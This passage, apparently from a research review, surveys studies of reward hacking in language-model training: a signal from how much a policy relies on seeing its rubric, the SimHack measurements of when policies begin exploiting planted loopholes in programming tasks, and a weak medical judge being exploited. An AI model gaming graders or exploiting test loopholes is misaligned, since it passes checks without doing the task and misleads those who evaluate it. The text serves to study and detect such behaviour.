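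The team also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the panel used the same rubrics, so this sign can't reveal flaws in them.

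Small trial runs can provide information that no pool of answers from the original policy contains. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited the loophole. Policies that started with more hacking did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt. Starting with easy problems or generating more answers per prompt could make onset earlier.

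This is consistent with the findings on exposure, which compared patterns under a fixed training procedure. To compare procedures, Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The simulation predicted the median onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new procedures, with an average error of 11 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each procedure had an error of 24 percent. The method needs a detector for the loophole, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has recognized.

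Most of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from flaws or behaviors that researchers planted. Lyu and colleagues used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the patterns made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples in the main runs. A larger policy may discover patterns outside the 14 types, and ordinary training data may make some patterns more common. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with larger Qwen policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Exploitation of the weak judge started at about the same level and grew by about the same amount as with the 7-billion-parameter policy.
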